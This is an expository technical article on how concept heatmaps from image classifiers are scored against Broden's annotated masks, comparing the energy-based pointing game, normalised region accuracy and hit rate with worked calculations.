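# Scoring concept heatmaps against annotated regions: energy pointing game, normalised region accuracy and hit rate on Broden

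## Concept maps, annotated masks and the Broden dataset

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. It outputs a class name and a score, but not what in the picture led to that answer. Concept-based methods try to explain the answer using concepts, which are things people have ordinary words for, such as an object, a part of an object, a colour or a material. Some of these methods also produce a concept map, a heatmap that gives each pixel a value for how strongly the method ties it to a named concept. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, graded concept maps with three scores: the energy-based pointing game, normalised region accuracy and the hit rate. All three compare the map with an annotated region of the image.

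Suppose a classifier processes a photograph of a cat, 224 pixels high and 224 wide, and an explanation method produces a concept map for "head", with high values in some places and low values in others. Separately, an annotator has outlined the cat's head, and the pixels inside the outline form the mask. If the head is about 40 pixels by 40, the mask holds about 1,600 of the image's 50,176 pixels, a mask share (m) of roughly 3%. Each of the three scores measures whether the map's high values fall on the pixels in the mask.

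### From channels to a map

Most concept maps start from values computed inside the classifier. A convolutional network processes an image in layers, and each layer contains many feature detectors, called channels (also "units", "filters" or "neurons"). Each channel measures how strongly its feature is present at every position in the image, and the resulting grid of values is its activation map. ResNet50, a widely used classifier and the main one in Kuroki and Yamasaki's tests, has four successive blocks of layers that end in 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels.

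Deeper layers have more channels but smaller grids. For a 224-pixel image, the last block of ResNet50 produces activation maps of only 7 by 7 cells. Each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so the cat's head takes up little more than one cell. The grid must be enlarged before it can be compared with a mask. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Broden dataset, does this by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel an average of the nearest grid values, weighted by how close they are. It places each grid value at the centre of the patch of image that can influence it. Enlargement adds no detail, and it turns a few coarse cells into a smooth blob whose edges fade over tens of pixels. A map from a deep layer therefore cannot follow the outline of a small object, however reliably the channel detects it.

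Transformer classifiers have no convolutional channels, so Kuroki and Yamasaki rearrange the outputs for the image's patches into a grid and use it as a set of activation maps.

The simplest concept map is an enlarged activation map from one channel. On the project website for *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues show a channel that responds to heads. It is channel 138 in the fifth convolutional layer of a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to classify places. A concept map can also be a weighted sum of several activation maps, as in *CE-FAM*. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) found in *Net2Vec* that weighted combinations match the masks better on average than the best single channel does.

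A concept map looks much like a saliency map, the older and more familiar kind of heatmap, and the two are easy to confuse. A saliency map shows where the evidence for a class lies. Grad-CAM, a standard method for drawing one, computes

$$M^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}$$

Here $A_k$ is the activation map of channel $k$ in the last convolutional layer, $p^c$ is the classifier's score for class $c$, and $\gamma$ is a normalising factor that turns the sum over grid positions into an average. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ measures how much the class score would rise if channel $k$ became slightly more active. The formula adds up the activation maps with these weights, and ReLU sets negative totals to zero. If the result for "cat" is bright over the animal's head, the user still has to guess whether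 the shape of the ears, the fur or the colour mattered. Kuroki and Yamasaki start from this complaint.

Their own maps use Grad-CAM's formula but replace the class score with a concept score. Each map therefore corresponds to a named concept, but because the formula no longer includes the class, a map for "head" does not depend on how much heads matter to the prediction "cat".

### The Broden dataset

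Bau and colleagues wanted to test every channel of a network against a vocabulary that ranged from colours to whole objects, so they merged five existing datasets into Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. ADE supplied scenes, objects and parts. Pascal-Context added more objects, Pascal-Part more parts, OpenSurfaces the materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset the textures. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) explain in their longer account of the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, that an automatic procedure rather than an annotator gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

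When merging the sources, Bau and colleagues combined synonyms so that each label corresponds to an English word, dropped positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least ten sample images. Kuroki and Yamasaki count 63,305 images and 1,197 distinct labels in the resulting dataset.

A pixel in Broden can carry several labels. In an example from Bau and colleagues, a black pixel that Pascal-Part marks as "left front cat leg" is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". One mask can therefore lie inside another, so a map concentrated on a cat's leg also lies wholly inside the "cat" mask. Some images also lack labels for concepts they contain, because each source annotated only its own kinds of concept. Material labels come only from OpenSurfaces, so a wooden table in a photograph from another source has no "wood" mask.

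Kuroki and Yamasaki score four of Broden's six concept types. The table combines their label counts, examples and frequencies with the average number of images per label that Bau and colleagues report.

| Concept type | Labels | Examples | Average images per label | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 584 | wall, sky, floor, tree | 491 | 271,047 |
| Part | 234 | head, leg, torso, arm | 854 | 132,414 |
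| Colour | 11 | black, grey, white | 59,250 | 651,776 |
| Material | 32 | wood, painted, fabric | 1,703 | 54,511 |

The four label counts add up to 861, but Fong and Vedaldi count only 682 concepts with masks. The difference is 179, and the counts for all six types exceed the 1,197 distinct labels by the same amount. Evidently some words appear under two types. For example, one source might annotate "door" as an object and another as part of a car.

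The frequency column seems to count pairs of a concept and an image that contains it. For colours and materials, it almost exactly equals the number of labels multiplied by the images per label. For objects and parts it is lower, perhaps because of the shared words. If so, the eleven colour labels account for 59% of all pairs. The average colour label occurs in about 94% of the images, so nearly every photograph has at least a few pixels of nearly every labelled colour. A plain average over all pairs would mostly reflect the colour scores. Kuroki and Yamasaki avoid this by averaging within each concept type and then averaging the four results.

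The two remaining types are scenes, with 468 labels, and textures, with 47. Their labels, such as "kitchen" or "chequered", apply to whole images. Kuroki and Yamasaki leave both types out because neither has masks. Using the full image as the mask would not help, since every map, including a random one, would lie entirely inside it.

### How Network Dissection used the masks

Bau and colleagues built the Broden dataset to name channels. They treated each channel as a program for outlining some concept, then looked for the concept it outlined best.

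For each channel $k$, Network Dissection runs all the Broden images through the network and collects the channel's activation values at every position. It sets a threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% of those values exceed. It then enlarges each activation map to the size of the mask and keeps the pixels at or above $T_k$. These pixels form a region $M_k(x)$ for each image $x$, which is empty if the channel's activation stays below $T_k$ throughout the image.

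To compare the region with the mask $L_c(x)$ for concept $c$, they used intersection over union (IoU): the number of pixels that the two regions share, divided by the number that at least one of them covers. It is 1 when the regions coincide and 0 when they do not touch. Bau and colleagues summed both quantities over the dataset before dividing:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

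Because the labelling is incomplete, the sums include only images with at least one label of the same concept type as $c$. A channel counts as a detector for a concept if this IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the channel is named after the one with the highest IoU.

The threshold on activations keeps IoU values low, so a cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it looks. Suppose a concept fills 5% of the pixels and a channel's regions fill 0.5%. Even if all of the channel's pixels lie on the concept, the IoU is only 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

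One of the project's published reports, *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, lists 102 of a layer's 256 channels under 64 concept names. Six of these channels are labelled "grass", with IoU values from 0.04 to 0.13. A user who wants a "grass" map from this layer therefore has six to choose from, and they will not agree on every image.

To test whether the automatic labels made sense to people, Bau and colleagues showed raters fifteen images per channel, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. They used AlexNet trained on places, and only those channels that raters had already found interpretable. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, against 91% of descriptions that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The names derived from the masks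 are thus reasonable for deep channels and rather poor for shallow ones. According to Bau and colleagues, Broden's colours and textures match only a minority of the shallow channels well.

### One score for a dataset, or one for each image

An explanation concerns a single image, and a channel whose label is right on average can still be wrong about that image. Fong and Vedaldi distinguish the two cases by computing both a "set IoU", which pools pixels over many images as above, and an individual IoU for each image.

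Pooling pixels across images and averaging the IoU of each image can give very different scores. Suppose two photographs each contain a head. In the first, a close-up, the mask has 10,000 pixels, and the map's region covers 8,000 of them and nothing else, so the IoU is 0.8. In the second, the head is far away and its mask has 100 pixels, but the region consists of 100 pixels elsewhere, so the IoU is 0. Pooling gives 8,000 shared pixels out of 10,200 covered, or 0.78, while averaging the two images gives 0.4. The failure on the small head barely lowers the pooled score, but it counts as much as the success on the large head in the average. Kuroki and Yamasaki score image by image.

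Network Dissection also applies one threshold per channel to the whole dataset, so a channel that is only weakly active in a photograph produces no region there and scores zero. Kuroki and Yamasaki instead take the top few per cent of each map's values, at several cut-offs, so every map yields a region even if all its values are low.

Scoring each image separately also has a drawback. A per-image score needs a mask of the concept in that image, so the test leaves out photographs without the concept. A method could therefore draw a confident "head" map on every Broden landscape without heads and keep the same score. When the intersection and union are pooled over a dataset, a "head" channel that activates on lampshades scores lower, because the lampshade pixels enlarge the union even in photographs without heads.

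### Localisation and faithfulness

Localisation is how well a map falls on the annotated region, while faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes, whether or not this matches human annotation. For the cat, localisation concerns whether the map for "head" falls on the head, and faithfulness concerns whether the classifier uses what is there when it predicts "cat".

A concept map can match the annotated mask without reflecting what the classifier relies on, and vice versa. For example, a map may trace an animal's head perfectly while the classifier's decision depends on the sofa the animal is lying on. The opposite case is a bigger problem for mask-based scoring. A classifier might recognise trains mostly by the rails beneath them, and an accurate map of what it treats as "train" would then spread over the rails, miss the mask and score badly. That score would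 correctly measure localisation but would be quite misleading as a judgement on the explanation.

Bau and colleagues ran an experiment that changed how well a network's channels matched the masks without changing its predictions. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new channel was a mixture of all the old ones. Undoing the rotation just before the next layer leaves every prediction exactly as it was, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotated network uses the same information in the same way, so the poor match between its channels and the masks cannot mean that it stopped relying on heads or grass. The experiment does not settle whether a good match means that the network uses the concept. Testing that requires altering the network or the image and checking whether the class score changes.

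Kuroki and Yamasaki evaluate a concept's region and its contribution separately. They score the region against masks, which lets them report averages over a whole dataset. They measure the contribution by overwriting channels and recording how far the class score drops. They write that no ground truth is available for contributions, and they judge those by looking at examples.

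## How the three scores are defined and where they came from

Kuroki and Yamasaki took the energy-based pointing game from research on saliency maps, where it had developed from a simpler test called the pointing game. They devised the hit rate and normalised region accuracy themselves, adapting the latter from an older measure based on IoU.

### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, wanted to know whether a saliency map for one class picks out the right object in a crowded photograph. In their test, the explanation method receives an image and the name of a class that appears in it, and draws a map for that class. Only the pixel with the highest value matters. If it lies on any annotated object of the class, the map scores a hit, and otherwise a miss. The accuracy for a class is

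$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

and the final score is the mean over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Zhang and colleagues ran the test on two collections of everyday photographs. The 4,952 images from Pascal VOC 2007 came with bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn around the objects, and the 40,137 from COCO came with masks. They widened the annotated regions in both collections by 15 pixels because one of the methods produced maps only 7 cells across on the shorter side. They had resized the images to 224 pixels on that side, so the margin is about half a cell. Without it, a coarse map could miss a small object because the centre of the nearest cell lies just outside the object.

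The test is trivial when one large object fills most of the image. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report results on a harder subset of images, in which the class covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. Always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.5% on all the Pascal images and 42.6% on the harder ones.

A test that uses only one pixel needs almost no processing of the map, which makes it easy to compare very different methods, but it ignores nearly everything a user would see. In *The Weighting Game* (Raatikainen and Rahtu, 2022), a map for "zebra" with 61.6% of its total value on the zebras and a map for "person" with only 14.7% on the people both count as hits. The paper's maps for "horse" and "boat" count as misses because the highest pixel falls just outside the mask, even though more than half of each map's value is inside it.

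### Two repairs

The original test also uses only classes that are present in the image, so it doesn't penalise a method for producing a strong map for an absent class. The Grad-CAM paper addressed this by testing maps for the classifier's five highest-scoring classes, whether or not they were present. If a map's highest value was below a set threshold, the class counted as rejected, and the rejection was a hit if the class was absent.

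None of the three scores used in *CE-FAM* includes this repair, since they leave out photographs without the concept.

The other repair uses more of the map. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, noticed that pointing at the centre also did surprisingly well on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They made the test harder by keeping just enough of the highest-valued pixels to hold a chosen percentage of the map's energy, the sum of its pixel values. The map scored a hit if the remaining area lay inside the object's box. They plotted the accuracy at different percentages. It falls as the percentage rises because a larger area is more likely to extend outside the box.

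Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, adopted the idea but counted pixels individually. (The second author is Ryohei Kuroki, not the Michihiro Kuroki of *CE-FAM*.) Each pixel above the threshold is a hit if it lies in the box and a miss otherwise, and the score is the share of these pixels that are hits. They also changed the meaning of "energy". They use 50% energy to mean half the number of pixels with a positive value, whereas Gu, Yang and Tresp use it to mean enough of the highest pixels to hold half of the total value. The same percentage can therefore select quite different regions of the same map.

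### The energy-based pointing game

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, dropped the threshold altogether. Their energy-based pointing game (EPG) has four steps:

1. Make a grid of the same size as the image, with 1 at every pixel inside the object's box and 0 everywhere else.
2. Multiply the saliency map by this grid, pixel by pixel, which removes everything outside the box.
3. Add up what remains.
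4. Divide by the sum of the whole map.

With $R(i,j)$ for the map's value at a pixel and $L$ for the annotated region, the score is

$$\mathrm{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in L} R(i,j)}{\sum_{(i,j)} R(i,j)}$$

If a map has a total value of 1,000 and 300 of it lies in the region, the EPG is 0.3. The division makes sense only if the map has no negative values, since these could cancel positive ones. The ReLU step in Grad-CAM and *CE-FAM* removes negative values.

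Zhang and colleagues had already computed sums like the one in the numerator, adding up a map's values inside candidate regions to find the region that best matched a phrase. Wang and colleagues used the sums to grade the map.

Their test images came from ImageNet's validation set, where a single object often fills most of the frame. They removed images in which the object filled more than half the frame, kept only those with one bounding box for the class, and drew 500 at random. *SS-CAM* (2020), which introduced a variant of the same method, repeated the measurement on 2,000 random validation images with three classifiers.

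*G-CAME* (2023) shows how far EPG can depart from the original pointing game. It compares saliency maps for object detectors, which are networks that find objects and draw boxes around them. An older method, D-RISE, placed its highest pixel inside the correct box 86% of the time, but only 18.4% of its maps' energy fell inside the box. The new method scored 98% on the pointing game and more than 65% on EPG. D-RISE therefore looks only slightly worse on the pointing game, even though most of the energy in its maps lies on the background.

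All three papers used boxes. A box around a cat also contains the floor between its legs, and any value the map places there counts as correct. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that masks would be more accurate and left them for future work. Replacing a box with a mask can only lower a map's EPG or leave it unchanged, because the mask lies inside the box. Box-based and mask-based EPG scores are therefore not comparable.

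Raatikainen and Rahtu presented the Weighting Game as a new metric, but it is essentially EPG with masks. They merge the masks of all objects of the class, then widen the result with a 9-by-9 window, which adds four pixels on every side. They widen it because the pixels just outside an object's edge may also matter to the classifier. This enlarges small regions considerably. For example, a square head of 40 by 40 pixels grows to 48 by 48, a 44% increase in area.

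Kuroki and Yamasaki's formula uses the mask without adding a margin. They report EPG mainly because it is a familiar benchmark, but object that it doesn't measure how much of the target the map covers. For example, a map with all its value on the tip of a cat's ear has a perfect EPG for "cat".

### The IoU curve and normalised region accuracy

A method can do well at placing its map on the right object but badly at covering the whole object, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues found this with two versions of their method. The plain version draws a map for, say, "elephant". The contrastive version subtracts a map for "not elephant", which leaves mostly the parts that distinguish an elephant. With the same type of classifier, the contrastive version scored 85.1% in the pointing game on the Pascal images, and the plain version scored 79.3%. For a second test, on ImageNet, they drew a box around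 the high values of each map and counted an error if its IoU with the annotated box was below 0.5. The contrastive version failed on 57.0% of the images and the plain version on 38.7%.

IoU measures coverage, but it compares regions with definite edges, which a heatmap lacks until it is thresholded, and any single threshold would be arbitrary. Kuroki and Yamasaki therefore started from visual explanation accuracy, which applies several thresholds and combines the results. They credit the measure to *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars, 2017) and *ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023). Both papers introduced explanation methods. *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* also introduced an8Flower, a dataset for evaluating visual explanations objectively, and *ODAM* covers heatmaps for individual objects found by a detector.

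In Kuroki and Yamasaki's version, each threshold $T_n$ separates the top $n$% of the map's pixels from the rest. The pixels at or above it form a region, and its IoU with the mask is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_n = \frac{|(R \ge T_n) \cap L|}{|(R \ge T_n) \cup L|}$$

Repeating this for increasing values of $n$ gives a curve of IoU against the percentage of pixels kept. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises it in one number. Because the threshold depends on rank, only the order of the pixels matters. For example, doubling the highest value in a map changes its EPG but not its curve.

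The AUC is hard to interpret on its own, because even a perfect map scores well below 1. Suppose a map ranks every pixel in the mask above every pixel outside it. While the kept region is smaller than the mask, it lies wholly inside the mask, and the IoU is $n/m$, where $n$ is now the fraction of pixels kept and $m$ is the fraction in the mask. The IoU reaches 1 when the two regions are the same size, then falls as $m/n$, because every further pixel lies outside the mask. The area under this ideal curve, $\mathrm{AUC}_{high}$, depends on the size of the mask. On Broden it averages 0.220 for objects and 0.089 for parts, which tend to be smaller.

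A random map sets the lower reference point. Its top pixels fall on the mask only in proportion to the mask's size, so the region shares about $nm$ of the image with the mask. Kuroki and Yamasaki explain this baseline in words and with a plotted example. The corresponding formula for its IoU is

$$\frac{nm}{n + m - nm}$$

This curve rises steadily to $m$. All the curves, including the ideal one, end there because the region is then the whole image. The area under this curve is $\mathrm{AUC}_{low}$, which also increases with the size of the mask.

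Normalised region accuracy (NRA) places a map's area between these two:

$$\mathrm{NRA} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC} - \mathrm{AUC}_{low}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{high} - \mathrm{AUC}_{low}}$$

An ideal map scores 1 and a random one 0. A map that tends to avoid the mask scores below 0.

The mean NRA depends on whether one normalises each image before averaging or averages the areas first. For objects, Kuroki and Yamasaki report a mean AUC of 0.145 for their own maps, with reference values of 0.056 and 0.220. Putting these three averages into the formula gives 0.54, but they report a mean NRA of 0.459. The difference suggests that they normalised each image separately, as their argument for the score requires.

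### The hit rate

Some methods, such as Network Dissection, look for a single channel that matches each concept, and for some concepts they find none. With no map to score, Kuroki and Yamasaki leave those cases out of the method's average EPG and NRA rather than assign them an arbitrary value. A method can therefore get higher averages by returning a match only when its confidence is high.

The hit rate closes this loophole by counting a missing map as a miss. A concept map is a hit if its NRA exceeds 0.5, and the hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of all concept-image pairs. Suppose a method scores 0.66, 0.52 and 0.48 on three of four pairs and draws no map for the fourth. Its mean NRA over the three pairs is 0.55, and its hit rate is 2 out of 4, or 0.5. The drawback is that the hit rate treats NRAs of 0.52 and 0.95 alike but counts 0.48 as a miss.

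The term "hit rate" is easy to confuse with measures from older work. Zhang and colleagues, and later *G-CAME*, count a hit when the highest-valued pixel lies in the annotated region. For Iwana and colleagues, each pixel can be a hit. A "hit rate" or "hit ratio" in a paper on saliency maps is usually unrelated to NRA.

### A calculation on twenty pixels

The grid below is a concept map of 4 rows and 5 columns. The four bold values lie in the mask, so the mask share is 4/20, or 0.2. The map is roughly correct but is shifted too far to the right.

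| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | **5** | **8** | 9 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 0 | **3** | **7** | 6 | 2 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This map is a miss in the original pointing game because its highest value, 9, lies just outside the mask. A margin of one pixel would make it a hit. Under Gu, Yang and Tresp's rule, the map misses at every percentage because the kept area always includes that 9. At 40% energy, Gu, Yang and Tresp would keep three pixels (9, 8 and 7), which together hold at least 20 of the map's total of 50. Iwana and colleagues would keep six of the fifteen positive pixels, four of them inside the mask, for a score of 0.67.

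For EPG, the values in the mask add up to 5 + 8 + 3 + 7 = 23, and the whole map to 50:

$$\mathrm{EPG} = \frac{23}{50} = 0.46$$

Widening the mask by one pixel on every side, as in the Weighting Game, would make it cover the first four columns and raise the score to 45/50, or 0.90. The increase is extreme because the grid is so small.

NRA first ranks the pixels from highest value to lowest: 9 (outside the mask), 8 and 7 (inside), 6 (outside), 5 and 3 (inside), then fourteen more outside. Each additional pixel kept raises $n$ by 5 percentage points. If $k$ pixels are kept and $h$ of them are in the mask, the kept region and the mask share $h$ pixels and together cover $k + 4 - h$, so the IoU is $h/(k + 4 - h)$. At $k = 3$, for example, two of the kept pixels are in the mask, so the IoU is 2/5.

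| Pixels kept ($k$) | In the mask ($h$) | IoU, this map | IoU, ideal map | IoU, random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.400 | 0.750 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.136 |
| 7 to 20, added up | 4 each time | 4.591 | 4.591 | 2.505 |
| Sum of all 20 | | 6.691 | 8.558 | 3.084 |
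| Sum divided by 20 (AUC) | | 0.335 | 0.428 | 0.154 |

From the sixth pixel on, the map has found the whole mask, and its IoU is $4/k$, the same as for the ideal map. The random column follows from the formula above, which for this grid becomes $k/(4k + 20)$. Dividing each sum by 20 gives the area under the curve, since each cut-off accounts for one twentieth of the horizontal axis. The result is

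$$\mathrm{NRA} = \frac{0.335 - 0.154}{0.428 - 0.154} = 0.66$$

The NRA exceeds 0.5, so the map is a hit by Kuroki and Yamasaki's definition, although it is a miss in the original pointing game. It would still be a hit if two outside pixels ranked above all four mask pixels, which would give an NRA of 0.58. With three such pixels, the NRA would drop to 0.43 and the map would no longer be a hit.

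## What the scores reward: calculations and checks of the metrics

An EPG of 0.3 can be a good result or worse than chance, depending on how much of the image the mask covers. Calculations with a few simple maps show what affects each score and reveal some choices that the published definitions don't specify.

### Chance levels

A uniform map has the same value at every pixel, so its EPG, the share of its total value inside the mask, equals the share of pixels inside the mask, $m$. Random noise has the same EPG on average. Chance level is 0.03 for the cat's head, which covers about 3% of the photograph, and 0.5 for a sky that fills half a photograph.

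Raatikainen and Rahtu write that on COCO, Grad-CAM maps for Swin-T, a transformer classifier, do worse than randomly distributed values. These maps score 14.6% in the Weighting Game, so chance must be above 14.6%. The 30.5% that Grad-CAM achieves with ResNet50, one of their best results, is therefore at most about twice chance. When they count only objects that cover less than 10% of the image, the 30.5% drops to 11.9%. Some of that drop is not due to the maps, because a uniform map would also score lower on small objects.

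One remedy is to weight the score by size, as *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) did for localisation. (LRP, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes a class score back through the network to the pixels.) For EPG, the simplest weighting would be to divide the score by $m$. A uniform map would then score 1 on every mask, but the maximum score would be $1/m$. A perfect map would score 100 on a mask covering 1% of the image and 2 on a mask covering half of it, so the smallest masks would dominate any average.

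NRA fixes both ends of the scale. Kuroki and Yamasaki print no closed form for the two reference areas, but both can be reconstructed from the curves they describe. The rising stretch of the ideal curve, $n/m$, forms a triangle of width $m$ and height 1, and integrating the falling stretch, $m/n$, gives a logarithm:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{high} = \frac{m}{2} + m\ln\frac{1}{m}$$

For a random ranking, integrating $nm/(n+m-nm)$ from 0 to 1 gives

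$$\mathrm{AUC}_{low} = \frac{m}{1-m} + \frac{m^2\ln m}{(1-m)^2}$$

These formulas fit the published averages only roughly. For objects, Kuroki and Yamasaki report an average $\mathrm{AUC}_{high}$ of 0.220, which corresponds to a mask share of about 7%. The second formula then gives an $\mathrm{AUC}_{low}$ of 0.060, while they report 0.056. For parts, their average $\mathrm{AUC}_{high}$ of 0.089 corresponds to a mask share of 2% and a calculated $\mathrm{AUC}_{low}$ of 0.019, while they report 0.015. The spacing of their thresholds may explain why the reported values are lower. Differences in mask size across Broden cannot, because averaging over them would push $\mathrm{AUC}_{low}$ above the calculated figure.

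Even so, the implied mask shares give a rough chance level for EPG on Broden of at least 0.07 for objects and 0.02 for parts. CE-FAM's maps for ResNet50 score 0.233 on objects and 0.067 on parts. Both scores are roughly three times the uniform map's score, so the maps do about equally well on objects and parts relative to chance, although the raw score for parts is much lower.

An NRA of 0 is the chance level for pixels in random order, but real maps consist of smooth blobs, which hit or miss the mask as a whole. If an image is divided into ten equal cells, one of which is the mask, a map that ranks the cells at random has an average NRA of about 0.06 rather than 0. Photographers also tend to place their subject near the middle, so a blob that is always in the centre would probably beat chance on both EPG and NRA without any information about the concept.

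### Two maps in opposite order

EPG and NRA can rank two maps in opposite orders. For a mask that covers 10% of the image, $\mathrm{AUC}_{low}$ is 0.083 and $\mathrm{AUC}_{high}$ is 0.280.

Map A puts all its value on a spot inside the mask that covers 1% of the image. Nothing lies outside the mask, so the EPG is a perfect 1.0. For NRA, the spot's pixels enter first and raise the IoU to 0.1, since they make up a tenth of the mask. The remaining 99% of the pixels all have the value 0. If they enter in random order, the IoU stays at 0.1 until the whole image is included. The area under the curve is just under 0.1, and

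$$\mathrm{NRA}_A = \frac{0.0995 - 0.083}{0.280 - 0.083} \approx 0.09$$

Map B spreads its value evenly over 20% of the image, an area that includes the entire mask. Half its value lies outside, so the EPG is 0.5. As its pixels enter, half of them fall on the mask, and the IoU climbs to 0.5 by the time all 20% are in. From there on the map has found the whole mask, and its curve is the same as the ideal one. The two stretches have areas of 0.061 and 0.161, which add up to 0.222:

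$$\mathrm{NRA}_B = \frac{0.222 - 0.083}{0.280 - 0.083} \approx 0.71$$

A therefore scores twice as high as B on EPG, while B scores eight times as high as A on NRA. Both rankings are valid, but they suit different uses. If the concept is "cat" and the user wants to know which animal in the picture the method has identified, a bright spot on the cat's ear is enough. If the user wants to see how far the concept extends, the spot is nearly useless and the oversized patch is fairly informative.

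### Tied pixels

Both calculations assumed that pixels with equal values enter one by one in random order. But the formula in *CE-FAM* keeps every pixel at or above the threshold, so pixels with the same value enter together. In map B, every pixel outside the top 20% is 0. At a cut-off of 21%, the threshold is 0, so the formula keeps the whole image and the IoU drops from 0.5 to 0.1 in one step.

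The table shows the effect on NRA for $m = 0.10$ if the two reference areas stay as they were.

| Map | EPG | NRA, ties in random order | NRA, ties enter together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: spot inside the mask | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B: twice the mask's area | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| The mask itself, used as a map | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

Map B changes from a hit to a miss, and even a perfect copy of the mask only just passes. If the mask share were 1%, the perfect copy would score 0.25.

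Real maps rarely have tied positive values, because enlarging a grid produces gradual transitions, but they often have many zeros. If the positive values all differ slightly and only the zeros are tied, map B scores 0.30 and the perfect copy 0.29. Map B scores higher because its larger positive area delays the point at which the zeros are included.

How much this matters depends on how many zeros the maps contain and how the code breaks ties. The ReLU step can set large parts of a map to zero, and maps built from segments are even more prone to the problem. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) finds a concept's region with a segmentation model that takes text prompts, then uses a Grad-CAM map to turn the segment into a graded map for scoring. If everything outside the segment is zero, ties cover most of the image whenever the concept is small. Breaking ties at random fixes this,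 as does computing the ideal and random curves with the same tie rule as the map's own curve.

### Mask size after normalisation

The normalisation aligns the two ends of the scale for masks of every size. Between them, size still matters.

Suppose a map makes the same relative error as map B by covering the mask and an equal area around it. Its AUC falls short of the ideal by about $0.58m$ for any mask small enough to leave room for the error. The distance between the two reference areas also grows with $m$, but more slowly because of the logarithm, so the same relative error lowers the score more on a large mask. The table assumes that ties enter in random order.

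| Mask share | EPG of a uniform map | $\mathrm{AUC}_{low}$ | $\mathrm{AUC}_{high}$ | NRA of a map with B's error | Largest even spread that still counts as a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.051 | 0.86 | 11 times the mask |
| 3% | 0.03 | 0.028 | 0.120 | 0.81 | 6 times |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.280 | 0.71 | 3.2 times |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.207 | 0.511 | 0.43 | 1.8 times |

A map with B's error has an EPG of 0.5 in every row. Its NRA halves from the first row to the last, and it no longer counts as a hit once the mask covers more than about a quarter of the image.

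The last column gives the size of the largest patch that could cover the mask evenly and still score above the hit rate's cut-off of 0.5. For a mask of 1% of the image, such as a bird's head, the patch may be eleven times as large as the mask, with an IoU of 0.09. For a mask of 30%, the patch may be less than twice as large. Kuroki and Yamasaki give no reason for choosing 0.5, and no single cut-off would correspond to the same overlap for masks of all sizes. Reporting the hit rate at several cut-offs would at least show whether the methods' ranking depends on the cut-off.

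Small concepts can still be hard to score well on. The errors in the table are relative to mask size, and a map that is off by a fixed number of pixels has a much larger relative error on a small mask than on a large one.

### From raw areas to reported averages

An appendix table in *CE-FAM* allows scores with and without normalisation to be compared on a ResNet50 classifier, for Kuroki and Yamasaki's own method and two earlier ones, CLIP-Dissect and WWW. Both earlier methods pair each concept with single channels of the classifier. They do this using a vision-language model, which places images and texts in one space so that their similarity can be measured. Each cell below gives the average raw AUC, then the average NRA from the paper's main results.

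| Concept type | Average $\mathrm{AUC}_{low}$ and $\mathrm{AUC}_{high}$ | CLIP-Dissect | WWW | CE-FAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.056, 0.220 | 0.124 → 0.327 | 0.114 → 0.322 | 0.145 → 0.459 |
| Part | 0.015, 0.089 | 0.034 → 0.265 | 0.034 → 0.230 | 0.044 → 0.316 |
| Colour | 0.051, 0.197 | 0.101 → 0.393 | 0.091 → 0.296 | 0.100 → 0.294 |
| Material | 0.036, 0.183 | 0.092 → 0.350 | 0.064 → 0.265 | 0.098 → 0.375 |

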